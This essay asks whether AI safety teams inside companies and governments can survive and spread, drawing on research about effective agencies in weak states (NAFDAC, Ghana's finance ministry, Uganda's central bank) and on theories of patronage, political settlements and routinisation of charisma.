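# Can competent AI safety groups inside labs and governments survive and spread?

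## What is a safety enclave, and what would count as survival or spread?

AI safety is the work of finding out how an advanced AI system might cause serious harm, through misuse, error or the pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, and preventing that harm. Much of it happens in small groups inside organisations that exist mainly for other purposes: companies that compete to sell AI models, and governments that want the industry to grow. One such group, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has outlasted the government that founded it. It opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has by contrast repeatedly dissolved its safety teams or moved their members to other groups.

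Political scientists and sociologists have long studied similar groups, such as a central bank, tax office or drug regulator that does its job well in a state where most agencies do not. They have asked how such agencies arise, who protects them and why so many decay. Their research covers some agencies from founding to collapse, which the history of AI safety is still too short to offer.

### Enclaves, hosts and patrons

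An enclave is a small group that is markedly more competent at its task, or more committed to it, than the organisation that houses it. That organisation is the host, a company or government that can fund the enclave, move it or close it. A patron is a person with power in the host, such as a president, minister or chief executive, who shields the enclave. (The word "patronage" means something else in this literature: handing public jobs and contracts to political supporters. Patrons often protect an enclave from exactly that.)

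Nigeria's food and drug regulator, NAFDAC, had a patron in President Olusegun Obasanjo. A military government had banned the agency from the country's ports in 1996. According to *The State that Works* (Roll, 2014), NAFDAC's new head, Dora Akunyili, asked Obasanjo in 2001 to let the agency back in, and he agreed, which closed a major route for counterfeit medicines. Such protection from the top seems typical. *Why do some bits of the State function* (Green, 2020), a review of a later book of case studies from several continents, reports that powerful heads of state usually created the effective agencies themselves and put outsiders in charge to get around political opponents.

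The definition of an enclave includes groups that differ from their surroundings in competence or in commitment. NAFDAC stood out from the rest of the Nigerian civil service for its competence. A safety team in an AI company works beside some of the most skilled engineers in the world, and may differ from them only in what it is committed to. Commitment is harder to observe than skill, and a team can lose it even if all its members stay.

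A group can be an enclave and still be connected to its surroundings. Hickey (2019), in *The politics of state capacity and development in Africa*, prefers "pockets" to "islands" because an island suggests an agency with no connection to the politics around it, and he wants to explain how those politics shape the agency.

### What researchers require of a pocket of effectiveness

"Pocket of effectiveness" is now the usual research term for what scholars had for decades called pockets of productivity, pockets of efficiency or islands of excellence. Michael Roll, who directed a study of such organisations in Nigeria for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, defines it as a public organisation that provides public services relatively effectively in a setting where most do not. His team applied four criteria. The most important was that the organisation was relatively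 effective at providing the service in its mandate. It also needed a mission to contribute to the public good, the capacity to do so at national level, and at least five years as a pocket of effectiveness. A group of experts listed the organisations that qualified and picked the seven most effective.

Two features of this test carry over awkwardly to AI. First, effectiveness is relative to the surroundings, so an organisation has to achieve less to qualify when its surroundings are worse. An enclave can therefore stop being one because its host has improved, which shouldn't count as a failure. Second, the test depends on the mandate, so if a host narrows a group's mandate, the group may still count as effective while doing a smaller job.

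Measurement is also a problem. Where statistics were scarce or poor, Roll's team relied on opinion polls, media reports and the judgement of informants. Hickey's project on African agencies used expert surveys to choose its cases. These methods partly measure reputation, which may lag behind the quality of the work.

We require persistence mainly because new agencies often do well at first and then decline, so two good years are weak evidence about the next ten. *Can 'Pockets of Effectiveness' trigger public sector transformation in Africa?* (Roll 2011) reviewed research on executive agencies, which are public bodies that governments move out of the ministries and give some control over their own affairs. Several studies had found that performance rose during a "honeymoon period" after the founding, then declined. New and well-paid professionals can change how things work for a while, but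 established interest groups quickly adapt and turn the agency to their own use.

The other reason is that what gets a pocket off to a good start may not be what makes it last. Roll's team assumed this, so they separated the emergence of a pocket from its persistence. Strauss (2023), in *Pockets of Effectiveness*, thinks that most attempts to create such an agency fail, that keeping one going is harder still, and that reversing a decline may be hardest of all.

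Five years is still a fairly low bar. NAFDAC met it under one leader, Akunyili, who ran the agency from 2001 until she joined the cabinet at the end of 2008. When Roll's team did its research, her successor had not been in office long enough for them to detect any significant change. So an agency can meet all of Roll's criteria without showing that it would survive the loss of its founder. Here, "institutionalisation" means the point at which a group's competence no longer depends on particular leaders or patrons, and the evidence for it has to come from successions. AISI, by contrast with NAFDAC, cannot reach five years before November 2028 but has already been through a change of government.

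### From a founder to an institution

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why successions are dangerous. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority. Under legal authority they obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. Under traditional authority they are loyal to a chief whose position custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority they obey a particular person because they believe that he or she has exceptional qualities. Charismatic authority depends on the followers' recognition, which tends to fade if the leader goes too long without proving those qualities again. Weber called the conversion of this personal authority into something durable the "routinisation" of charisma. Swatos, in an encyclopedia entry on the idea, describes several outcomes: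 an heir may inherit the charisma, a set of rules may replace it, or it may attach to an office regardless of who holds it. The pressure for this change comes largely from the followers. *Depersonalized Charisma in Institutional History*, an online essay on Weber, stresses their interest in settling the rules of succession and recruitment, which they cannot do while everything depends on one person. Weber observed in *Economy and Society* that the process is seldom smooth, since people do not easily forget personal claims on the founder's charisma. Roll's Nigerian cases fit this account rather well. He found that the heads of the two agencies he described in most detail relied on an "authority of personality", which he judged more powerful than the authority of their office. They had partly hand-picked their senior managers, who felt a personal loyalty to them. This personal authority and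 loyalty help an agency while the founder is there, but a successor does not inherit them.

In *Leadership in Administration*, first published in 1957, the American sociologist Philip Selznick treated an organisation as a tool that people design to reach a goal and can discard when a better one turns up. An organisation becomes an institution when people come to value it for itself, "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, the test is expendability, meaning whether members would discard the structure once it became less efficient. This is different from the independence of leaders and patrons defined above. An agency that people value for itself is hard to close, which protects its competence while it has any. But the same attachment can keep the agency open long after it has stopped doing its job well, so survival in Selznick's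 sense helps safety work but doesn't prove that it is being done.

### Four things that can survive, and three ways to spread

A safety group's leader, team, function and competence can each outlast the others, so its survival has to be judged separately for each. The function is the group's task, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A leader can keep a title while the staff gradually leaves, and a team can keep its name while its host lab or government gives it other work. Another department can take over the function but may not know how to perform it. Competence can leave with the people who had it, or remain in methods, records and training.

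The Salt Inspectorate of Republican China, a tax agency with Chinese and foreign staff, lasted under various names from 1913 to 1949, but the organisation, its function and its working practices did not always survive together. By Strauss's account, the Nationalist government abolished the agency in 1927–28 and was then persuaded to restore it, because the government was weak and badly needed the steady revenue that the salt tax promised. During the war with Japan, the Inspectorate grew fourfold amid uncontrolled recruitment and inflation. The organisation and the tax continued, but the practices that had made the agency effective broke down, so its continued existence in the mid-1940s would be a misleading measure of success.

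The same distinctions help with AI companies. When a company dissolves a safety team and moves its members into product teams, it may call the change integration, and it may be right, but the same change could also mean that the enclave has died. To tell which, we need to know who now does the safety team's work, whether they do it as well, and whether anyone still has the standing to recommend delay.

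That success would count as spread within the host, where other parts of the same company or government adopt the enclave's methods. The Salt Inspectorate managed this briefly in the mid-1930s, when it was a model for new divisions of the finance ministry. Competence can also spread to similar organisations, such as a rival company or another country's institute. Roll reports that NAFDAC became a model for other African countries, though people can admire a model without learning to do the same work.

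A practice can also spread into law, when the state requires what one group had adopted by choice. Nigeria's agency against human trafficking, NAPTIP, began this way. The wife of the country's vice-president founded a campaigning organisation in 1999, and she, civil society and international organisations helped bring about a 2003 act that made fighting trafficking the statutory job of a new agency. The equivalent for AI would be a law requiring every developer to run tests that a single team devised. Law is good at preserving a function but does much less for competence, since a statute can require a test without supplying anyone who knows how to run it.

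### How far the comparison holds

A weak state and an AI company fail their enclaves in different ways. In the weak state skill is short and patronage decides who gets the jobs. Roll asks his readers to imagine a German bureaucrat posted to the rural north of Nigeria, without reliable pay, fuel for the official motorbike or the forms that headquarters should have sent months ago. An AI company has skill and equipment in plenty, but the market rewards it for speed. Findings about how an agency recruits able people in a corrupt civil service may therefore tell us little about a company's safety team, while findings about how an agency keeps the protection of a powerful person should tell us more. (Government AI institutes fall somewhere in between. Britain is not a weak state, but the people who can probe the newest models are scarce, and companies want them too.)

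The larger difference between pockets of effectiveness and safety teams is their effect on the host's income. Many of the best-known pockets are revenue authorities, which Roll treats as a special kind of organisation because a government has an obvious interest in an agency that collects its income. A safety team often asks its host to forgo income by delaying a release or withholding a product. If rulers protected effective agencies only when they brought in money, the outlook for safety teams would be poor.

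Central banks are the closer parallel. A government that can make its central bank create money or hold down interest rates can spend freely before an election, and the public suffers inflation afterwards. A central bank that refuses frustrates its ruler now to prevent later harm to many people. A safety team that recommends delay does something similar and invites the same pressure. Hickey mentions that the governor of Uganda's central bank used the international press to help defend the bank's autonomy before the 2016 elections. Yet central banks have survived often enough that researchers count them among the standard examples of effective agencies.

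Pockets of effectiveness have one advantage over safety teams, which is that their performance is easier to judge. Strauss points out that those in the five African countries of the 2023 study all belonged to the economic side of the state, mainly finance ministries, tax authorities and central banks. She thinks this is partly because their tasks are measurable, people broadly agree on the goals, and results arrive within months or a year, so superiors can tell good performance from bad. A central bank can point to the inflation rate, but when a safety team persuades its company to hold back a model and no disaster follows, it is usually very hard to tell whether releasing the model would have caused one.

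## How does a group become competent when the organisation around it is not?

Researchers have offered dozens of explanations for why one agency works well while its neighbours do not, and the ease of judging its results is only one of them. The political scientist David Leonard sorted the existing explanations into five groups in *Where Are 'Pockets' of Effective Agencies Likely in Weak Governance States* (2008). Almost all of these explanations came from studies of a few successful agencies. Each study tended to add hypotheses, and hardly anyone had checked which mattered most.

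### Management or politics?

Leonard's groups begin inside the agency and move outwards to the society around it.

| Group | Supposed main cause of good performance | A hypothesis from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Management | How leaders run the agency | An agency does better if it hires for competence and rewards good work |
| Function | The nature of the agency's work | An agency does better if its results are quick, strong and easy to identify |
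| Political process | How reformers introduce changes, and in what order | A reform is likelier to survive if people feel its benefits before its costs |
| Political institutions | The powers of presidents, legislatures and parties | The more people can veto a reform, the harder it is to start and the likelier it is to last |
| Political economy | Who holds power in the society, and what they want from the state | An agency does better if the people it serves organise around common interests, and not around a politician who hands out favours |

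All five could be true to some extent, so the argument is about their relative weight. The best evidence for management came from Milton Esman and Norman Uphoff's comparison of 150 local organisations for rural development. They found that performance was more closely associated with how an organisation was run than with its surroundings. Uphoff also told Leonard that he could see no effect of where an organisation sat within government in a later set of 18 successes, seven of them in the public sector. But the 150 were not a representative sample, because they were all organisations that someone had already documented, and they did not include government agencies proper.

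Leonard accepts that good management probably correlates most strongly with success, and thinks this is because it is the cause closest to the result. He is puzzled that so few agencies practise it, when almost everyone agrees on what it consists of and aid donors have spent heavily on teaching it, with little effect. He concludes that the interests and powers around an agency are the largest ultimate cause. They shape a country's political institutions, which shape how reforms come about. Together with the agency's task, these conditions influence who leads it and which methods the leader can use.

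This is Leonard's judgement of the literature, and he did not test it. He warned readers not to treat it as deterministic, since social scientists can almost never predict more than half of the variation in human affairs. The journal version, *'Pockets' of effective agencies in weak governance states* (2010), objects to both political determinism and "a naïve faith that all is equally possible to those ...".

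I think the failure of aid projects is fairly weak evidence that politics is the cause. Training may fail because politicians obstruct it, but it may also fail because a project trains one or two people in each of many offices, then sends them back to colleagues who go on working as before. If so, a government could do better by putting the same people in different places, without any change in national politics.

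### Twenty able people in one office

In *Patchwork Leviathan*, the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell (2020) argues that in a state like Ghana, where competent and public-spirited officials are rare, they achieve little if the government scatters them, but enough of them in one place can transform an office. An earlier conference paper, *Charisma and Subcultural Bureaucracy* (McDonnell, 2014), describes these scarce officials more specifically as people with some experience of orderly, rule-bound administration and an inclination towards it.

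The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a government has twenty offices of 25 people each, and twenty of its 500 officials are able and conscientious. Suppose too that an office adopts their way of working once they make up 40 per cent of it, or ten people. An able official does a full day's useful work each day in such an office, but only a fifth of that anywhere else, because files go missing, colleagues don't turn up and superiors ask for favours.

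If a government spreads twenty able officials across twenty offices of 25 people, each makes up 4 per cent of an office and no office changes. Together they do four days' useful work per day. If it places all twenty in one office, they make up 80 per cent of the staff and do twenty days' useful work per day, and the other five people may start to work the same way.

The fivefold gain depends entirely on the threshold. If able officials did the same amount of work anywhere, the total would be the same however the government distributed them. A real office probably doesn't have so sharp a threshold, but the argument depends on something like it. The threshold may also be a reason not to spread a good group too soon. Two offices with ten able officials each would do as much work as one office with twenty and reach twice as far, but a single resignation would put either office below the threshold.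 The office with twenty could lose ten and still meet it.

Concentrating competent people harms the nineteen offices that each lose the one person who was doing some of their work properly. I assumed in the example that this loss is small, but it would be much larger if one of those offices ran a hospital's medicine store and lost its only careful official.

### Recruiting, cultivating and protecting a unit

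McDonnell did almost two years of fieldwork in Ghana. According to the review essay *Bureaucrats at Work* (DeMattee, 2021), she drew on a hundred interviews and studied four units that were unusually effective and honest. Two deal with the public: the commercial courts, which settle business disputes, and the part of the telecommunications regulator that monitors broadband. The other two serve the state: the finance ministry's Policy Analysis and Research Division, which works on the budget, and the central bank department that analyses monetary policy and financial stability. For each of the four, McDonnell also studied a unit in the same parent agency that did comparable work less well. She then looked for the same pattern in published histories of agencies in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and China.

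Her theory is called "clustered distinctiveness". As DeMattee summarises it, a unit can stay different from the organisation around it if its managers can recruit the people they want, build a subculture of impartial and effective work among them, and protect the team from outside influences that would undermine it. Recruitment matters most at the start. A manager who has to accept whoever the ministry sends will soon have an office much like the others, so under this theory managers need discretion over personnel.

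The officials in these units tend to have a first degree from a leading Ghanaian university and an advanced or professional degree from abroad. McDonnell calls this a "dual habitus" ("habitus" is a sociologist's word for the habits and expectations that people absorb from their upbringing and training). The local degree gives them credibility and connections at home, and the foreign one gives them technical knowledge and the unwritten know-how that comes from seeing the work done well. An official trained only abroad might not know whom to ask for a missing budget figure, while one trained only in Ghana might never have seen a well-run budget office.

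It is less clear that a unit has to pay more to attract such people. Green lists salaries above the civil service average among the success factors in the case studies he reviewed. But *Proto-Bureaucracies* (Prasad 2022) surveyed a wider literature and found no clear conclusion. Some effective agencies pay more, but many others, including some that McDonnell studied, pay no more than elsewhere and may even pay less. One explanation might be that able people value working with others like them, so they may prefer a unit where such people are concentrated to a better-paid job in an ordinary office.

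During cultivation, conduct that is unusual elsewhere becomes normal within the unit. An official who refuses a favour would seem difficult in a typical office, but not in one where most colleagues would refuse it too. According to Prasad, intensive training, often abroad, speeds this up, as do customs that bind the group together, such as living close to one another and apart from other people. Staff come to believe that their organisation is special and that working there is an honour.

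Members of these units still experience good administration as a project that requires "heroic commitment", McDonnell (2016) writes in a conference paper also called *Patchwork Leviathan*. An official in a well-run civil service can follow procedure because everybody else does, but officials in the Ghanaian units have to keep procedures in use on top of their formal duties. This extra work probably makes exhaustion a bigger danger for these units than for a good office in a good civil service.

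Even a unit that has the right people and habits still depends on the organisation around it. McDonnell's 2017 article on the same research calls this condition "interstitial bureaucracy", where an interstice is a niche that is distinct from the wider organisation but embedded in it, with practices at odds with the dominant ones. The finance ministry's budget analysts can check their own calculations, but they can't produce a budget without figures from other offices, and the central bank's analysts are in much the same position. Both units therefore have to plan for partners who are late or wrong, and for interruptions to their own work.

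In *On the ground in Ghana*, a 2018 profile by her university, Notre Dame, McDonnell describes one way all four units do this. They deliberately build in redundancy, so that several people have the same skills and even the same information. A textbook bureaucracy gives each official a separate area of responsibility, which is efficient as long as everyone is at work and every file arrives. Ghanaian officials face health problems and social demands on their time that their American counterparts usually don't, so a unit with only one person for each task would often come to a halt. McDonnell compares the practice to spacecraft engineering, where designers give up some efficiency for reliability.

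Another invented example shows roughly how much this can help. Suppose a report has five parts, each part can be written by only one analyst, and each analyst is away one day in five. All five are present on only about 33 per cent of days (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). If each analyst also learns the part of the next analyst in a ring, two people know each part. The unit then fails to produce the report only when two neighbours in the ring are away together, so the same five people can produce it on about 84 per cent of days, provided that those present have time for the extra work. A lone able official in an ordinary office has no colleague to learn the other part, so this protection is available only once able people are concentrated in one unit.

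Merit hiring also makes enemies, in a way that Prasad thinks earlier research missed. Where people expect a successful relative or ally to find them a job, an agency that hires by examination looks disloyal. It also leaves many disappointed applicants, who are likely to be poorer on average than those it hires, because preparing for the examination takes time and money. Prasad interviewed 54 people individually, and others in four groups, at two of the Indian Institutes of Technology, which admit undergraduates strictly by rank in a national examination. The institutes train just over one per cent of India's college students but receive more than a quarter of the government's higher education budget, so it is easy to see why some people resent them.

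Prasad argues that successful agencies survive by outwardly conforming to local expectations while making important decisions on merit. A safety team might similarly help with its company's ordinary work so that colleagues see it as on their side. But that work could gradually take up all of the team's time.

McDonnell's study is stronger than most in this field because it compares effective units with ordinary ones in the same parent agency. But she began with units that were already succeeding, so her sample would leave out any managers who gathered good people, built a subculture, tried to protect it and still failed. The study is better evidence of how effective units work than of how often the method succeeds. McDonnell also says little about why anyone let these managers choose their own staff. Abdulai, who has studied the politics of effective agencies in Ghana, puts more weight on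 whether an agency's head is loyal enough to the government of the day to earn its protection.

### Does the nature of the task explain more?

DeMattee also notes that McDonnell's Ghanaian units all seem to need technical experts, so perhaps they did well because specialised work is easier to do well, or at least easier to defend from interference. McDonnell tried to answer this with her foreign cases, which performed quite different functions, but DeMattee thinks the question is still open.

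The argument that the task matters most is older than her research. Leonard traces it to the economist Albert Hirschman, Arturo Israel's study of World Bank projects and the political scientist James Q. Wilson. On this view, agencies do better when their work has high "specificity", meaning that its effects are intense, arrive soon, are easy to identify and fall on people who are aware of them. If such an agency does badly, the people it serves notice and complain, and its managers know what to fix. If an agency's goals are in dispute, or nobody can tell whether its work achieved them, outside pressure is as likely to confuse managers as to motivate them.

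Leonard rates curative medicine high on specificity because patients know when they have recovered, even if they don't understand the treatment. It also scores high on autonomy, because doctors have qualifications that outsiders recognise and politicians hesitate to overrule them. In preventive medicine, anyone can understand a vaccination, but its value is visible only occasionally, when a disease breaks out among unvaccinated people. Professionals still run preventive services, but they have less power than their colleagues in hospitals. Tax collection has visible results but little autonomy. Agricultural extension, which means sending advisers out to farmers, scores low on both, and Leonard expects it to be among the least promising places for a pocket of effectiveness.

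The evidence for this theory is mixed. Leonard admits that he sometimes finds specificity hard to apply, and he notes that the political scientist Merilee Grindle did not find an agency's function to be a good predictor of its success. McDonnell's design also counts against the strongest version of the theory, because if the task alone determined performance, her effective units and the comparable ones beside them should have performed alike. But her successful Ghanaian units all did specialised work, so a suitable task may still be necessary, with good recruitment and protection determining which of the suitable units succeed. I find this the most plausible reading of the two bodies of work together.

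*Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, a much larger study by Rasul, Rogger and Williams, gives some guidance on managing work that is hard to measure. It matched a survey of civil servants in 45 Ghanaian civil service organisations to administrative records of more than 3,600 tasks and projects. Both management and output varied widely within this one government. Other things being equal, organisations that gave their staff more autonomy and discretion delivered more, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring delivered less. In the later version, *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity*, better management overall was associated with completing more tasks.

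These are correlations, and causation may run the other way, since a manager may well start monitoring people because they are not finishing their work. The records also measure whether staff completed a task, not whether it was worth doing. The Blavatnik School of Government's *A balancing act of management approaches*, a commentary for British civil servants, concludes that clearly defining what a team should produce can raise task completion, and that autonomy may itself motivate people. A manager can do both by defining the product clearly and letting staff decide how to make it.

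### What this implies for AI safety work

AI safety resembles preventive medicine more than tax collection or surgery, because a team can show its superiors how many tests it ran before a release and what it found, but seldom what harm it prevented. Some of the work is easier to measure. When a tester gets a model to give instructions for making a weapon, the failure is immediately clear, and the engineers can check whether their fix worked. It is much harder to judge whether a model would pursue goals of its own in conditions that nobody has tried yet.

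If the theory about tasks is right, safety teams should become competent at measurable work first, and may never become as good at the rest. Their hosts could make the imbalance worse. Israel believed that managers could create artificial measures for work that lacks natural ones, to give it the same incentives as tax collection. Leonard reports that later research found harmful side effects, because such measures distort the work. A company that rewarded its safety team for the number of tests completed would probably get many tests, most of them similar to ones the team already knew how to run.

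Preventive medicine also suggests that a profession with standards set outside the employer can partly take the place of visible results, because a health officer can then appeal to more than the minister's opinion. AI safety has nothing like a medical licence, but Leonard includes a looser version, from Anthony Bebbington and Willy McCourt, in which staff belong to a network of outside experts and like-minded activists without being a formal profession. For a safety team, this would mean members who know how their company trains and releases its models and who also care what researchers elsewhere think of their work. McDonnell found a similar combination of local and outside knowledge in Ghana.

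Her argument for concentration may therefore apply especially strongly to work that is hard to measure. Any superior can recognise a good official when results are visible, but otherwise often only other specialists can tell careful work from careless work, and a specialist alone in a product team may have nobody nearby who can judge. The threshold matters here too, since in a company the scarce quality may be commitment to safety, and one committed person among twenty-four colleagues with a launch date may come to think as they do. But a group's ability to judge its own work does not give outsiders a reason to believe its judgement, so the minister or chief executive who decides whether to keep the group has to take much of its competence on trust.

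## Why do rulers protect an effective agency, and when do they stop?

A president who protects effective agencies gives jobs to well-qualified strangers instead of supporters, and does without money that the central bank could create to pay for his election campaign. Some presidents do this for years and then stop, even though the agencies are still doing their jobs well. To explain why, researchers have asked what else a president could do with the jobs and the money, and how badly he needs them at the time.

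### The politician's dilemma

*Politician's Dilemma* (1994), Barbara Geddes's study of Latin American governments, describes the choice as a conflict between national goals and political survival. A politician may believe that the country needs a competent civil service and still have to reward the people who keep him in office. He faces this conflict even if he cares about policy, because he can seldom carry out a policy after losing office.

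Voters give little help to a ruler who wants honest administration. Wikisum's *Geddes*, graduate students' notes on Geddes's book, explains that most people would gain from honest administration but will campaign for it only if doing so offers them more than the favours they can get through a local politician's small circle. They also often lack the information to tell whether someone who promised reform has delivered it.

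Geddes used a series of games to work out when legislators would nevertheless vote to hire officials on merit. The figures below are made up but follow her logic. Parties A and B would each win half the vote if neither handed out jobs to supporters. With equal patronage, each party can take 4 percentage points of the vote from the other by handing out jobs. With unequal patronage, A can take 8 points and B only 2.

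| Who hands out jobs | Vote shares with equal patronage (A–B) | Vote shares with unequal patronage (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties | 50–50 | 56–44 |
| Only A | 54–46 | 58–42 |
| Only B | 46–54 | 48–52 |
| Neither party | 50–50 | 50–50 |

Neither party should give up patronage alone. If patronage is equal and A gives it up while B carries on, A's share of the vote falls from 50 to 46 per cent. A law that binds both parties moves them from the first row to the last, and with equal patronage neither loses any votes. Both should then support the law if opposing it would lose them even one point among voters who want reform. With unequal patronage, A would lose six points under the same law, so it will block the law unless it expects to lose more than six points by doing so. B would gladly pass the law but is usually too small to do so.

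So reform needs a roughly equal split of patronage between the largest parties and some further reason for them to give it up, such as public anger. Public anger was high in the United States after a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield in 1881. According to Wikisum, voters then voted out the Republican majority in the House of Representatives for failing to pass reform, and the Republicans passed it before the Democrats could take their seats.

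Geddes (1991), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Reform in Latin American Democracies*, also predicted that legislators would extend a first reform more often where the top parties stayed evenly matched. She compared Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Uruguay and Venezuela, which had similar cultures, colonial institutions and levels of development. A later study, *When the Victor Cannot Claim the Spoils*, drew on 130 interviews and compared reforms in Paraguay, the Dominican Republic and the United States. It supports the related idea that a president gains more from merit hiring when his challengers control other branches of government and have patronage jobs to give out, because reform stops them from giving out those jobs.

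### Why protect only a few agencies?

A president who needs government jobs to reward supporters may still allow merit hiring in the few agencies he most needs. Juscelino Kubitschek, president of Brazil from 1956 to 1961, promised rapid growth in energy, transport and industry, and his Target Plan set numerical goals for each. He bypassed much of the ordinary civil service by giving work to new executive groups that reported directly to him. The other ministries could still give jobs to supporters.

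Geddes covers this period in *Insulation and the Struggle for Reform in Brazil, 1930-1964*, a chapter of her book, and an appendix assesses how far the government met the plan's targets. She found that Brazilian agencies were more effective when they were protected from partisan pressure and recruited and promoted people on merit. It is harder to tell how much of the difference came from these protections and practices, because Kubitschek probably gave his protected agencies the projects he cared about most, and a president's favourite project tends to get money and quick decisions as well as good staff.

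The Brazilian arrangement also suggests why enclaves are so common. Protecting one is much easier for a ruler than reforming everything around it. A chief executive can fund a small safety team without changing how the rest of the company decides what to release. But an agency that owes its position to this kind of bargain has little protection if the ruler later wants its jobs or money too.

### Concentrated and dispersed power

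Hickey's project studied why some rulers keep such a bargain longer than others. Its main idea is the political settlement, the distribution of power among a country's elites. Power is concentrated when one bloc dominates and its leader has little to fear from rivals inside or outside it, and dispersed when several groups have a realistic chance of taking over.

*Political settlement dynamics and the emergence and decline of bureaucratic pockets* (Abdulai 2021) explains how the distribution of power should affect an agency. Where power is dispersed, a ruler has to hold his coalition together by giving jobs, contracts and tax exemptions to powerful factions, and he prefers policies that show results before the next election. Officials also answer to more people. Where power is concentrated, the ruler can refuse more of these demands and expects to still be in office when a slow reform produces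 results.

Rough arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that building a good tax office uses up one unit of a ruler's political support now and brings back three units in six years. A ruler with a 95 per cent chance of staying in office each year has about a 74 per cent chance of still being in office then, so the expected return is 2.2 units. Another ruler may care just as much about the country but have only a 75 per cent chance each year. That ruler has an 18 per cent chance of lasting six years, so the expected return is about half a unit, which is less than the support used up.

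Security alone might make a ruler complacent. As Strauss summarises the theory, rulers with concentrated power are especially likely to plan far ahead when they believe their regime's existence is in danger. A ruler can try to win an election by spending money this year, but to survive an invasion or a civil war he needs revenue and a working administration. Rwanda is the study's clearest example. A government with a narrow, minority base took power after the 1994 genocide and committed itself to building a strong state. Its finance ministry, tax agency and central bank all perform well, and its leaders have let these agencies learn from mistakes without punishing them.

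Hickey and his colleagues began with Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia, which they chose to represent different types of settlement. They later added Kenya. In Ghana, Abdulai chose his agencies by surveying 24 experts from universities, government, civil society and aid donors. The finance ministry ranked highest among ministries, the central bank among regulators and the revenue authority among other agencies. He checked these choices against earlier research and performance data, then used 64 interviews to trace how each organisation had changed.

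The experts made similar choices in the other countries. Strauss gives two reasons for this besides measurable results. First, rulers readily see a finance ministry as essential to their survival, because they have needed taxes and loans for as long as there have been states, whereas most took on public health and welfare much later. Second, economic agencies deal with fairly few members of the public. A budget office can work for months without meeting anyone who wants a favour, while a health service meets such people every day. The study therefore offers more evidence about how rulers treat agencies whose work they already want than about how they treat agencies that mainly get in their way.

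### Ghana under electoral competition

Power in Ghana has moved from dispersed to concentrated and back again, while the finance ministry and the central bank have kept broadly the same tasks. Soldiers overthrew the first president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966, and seven short-lived governments ruled over the next fifteen years. They ignored most technical advice and reversed one another's policies. Inflation passed 100 per cent in 1977, 1981 and 1983, when it peaked at 123 per cent.

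Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer, seized power in Ghana for the second time at the end of 1981. Economic decline had discredited the established politicians, and Rawlings relied on a few economists who had no power base of their own. Researchers call such people "technopols" because they combine technical skill with political influence. Kwesi Botchwey ran the finance ministry for about ten years, and G. K. Agama ran the central bank for about nine. From independence in 1957 until 1982, finance ministers had lasted less than three years on average.

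This protection let the central bank take unpopular steps. It refused to print money, raised interest rates and withdrew the 50-cedi note from circulation, which badly hurt the middle class. Inflation fell and the banks became healthier from the mid-1980s. The finance ministry also got better at keeping spending within the budget, which Abdulai considers its hardest task.

Rawlings allowed multiparty elections in 1992, and the position of his finance minister, Botchwey, soon weakened. Botchwey tried to control the borrowing of the state oil company, whose head was a close ally of Rawlings. He resigned in August 1995, mainly because he could not restrain the public sector's spending demands, and the government then removed much of his technical team. Inflation rose sharply in 1995 and 1996. From then on, the budget deficit tended to rise in election years.

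The 2004 election was an exception. President John Kufuor had a strong finance minister, Yaw Osafo-Maafo, and the deficit that year was a moderate 3.2 per cent of GDP. Kufuor moved him out of the ministry immediately after the election, according to some accounts because his refusal to spend more had deprived the ruling party of campaign funds. In the next election year, 2008, the deficit reached 14.9 per cent of GDP. The central bank had lent the government nothing in the previous three years, but in 2008 it lent a sum equal to 38.7 per cent of the previous year's tax revenue to finance the deficit. The world financial crisis also began that year, so the election may not explain the whole increase in the deficit.

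Abdulai found that the ministry's staff still had the expertise to prepare a budget and were well motivated, although their pay was relatively low. They could produce a sound plan in any year, but the government had less use for it in an election year. In the election year of 2016, the roads ministry overspent its original budget by 2,167 per cent.

### Uganda under one president

Uganda's central bank lost and partly regained its protection under one president, Yoweri Museveni. *The politics of central banking in Uganda* (Hickey and Matsiko, 2023) traces the bank's record from 1986, when Museveni's rebel army took power, to early 2019. The table shows the paper's inflation figures beside Museveni's main political need at each stage.

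| Period | What Museveni needed | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–89 | Money for an ambitious programme of change | 191% on average |
| 1995–2005 | Economic recovery and foreign support | 4.9% on average |
| 2011 | Money to win an election | Nearly 19% on average, with a peak of 30.5% |
| 2013–16 | No repeat of the 2011 price rises | Between 3% and 6% |

At first the central bank released money to ministries based on the revenue they predicted, regardless of what the government collected. A budget crisis in early 1992 gave Emmanuel Tumusiime-Mutebile, a senior official and former Marxist economist, a chance to change this. He persuaded Museveni that uncontrolled spending was indiscipline, like indiscipline in an army. The government then moved to a monthly cash budget. One central bank official recalled that prices stopped rising within three months. The bank gained its independence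 in 1993, and Mutebile became its governor in 2001.

Museveni benefited from protecting effective economic agencies during these years. The economy grew quickly, and *Pockets of effectiveness, political settlements and technopols in Uganda* (Hickey, Bukenya and Matsiko, 2021) argues that the agencies helped him show foreign governments and lenders that his regime was legitimate. By the late 2000s he needed this less, because oil discoveries and Chinese investment had made Western aid less important. A strong opponent had also shaken him in the 2006 election. A former finance ministry official remembered him asking why they could not let inflation go above 5 per cent.

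Before the 2011 election, the central bank sold large amounts of government debt to raise cash for the government. Mutebile later denied printing money but admitted that he could not tell how much of the cash had been spent on campaigning. The government also took $700 million from the country's reserves to buy six Russian fighter jets, which left the bank less able to support the currency. Rising food prices and bank lending also contributed to inflation, but a report for the European Union concluded that the other economic causes could not fully explain it.

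Museveni had been president throughout, Mutebile had been governor since 2001, and the bank was still independent in law, so it is hard to blame the failure on a weaker leader or a worse statute. The most likely explanation is that Museveni's political needs had changed.

Protests over the cost of living then frightened the government, and low inflation became politically valuable again. With Museveni's support, the bank raised its main interest rate to 23 per cent in November 2011. Inflation fell below 10 per cent by the end of 2012, though economic growth slowed sharply. Before the 2016 election, bank officials raised interest rates well ahead of the vote and warned ministers and the president's office that another bout of spending could bring worse unrest than in 2011. The warning worked, at least for that election, because it was about Museveni's own survival.

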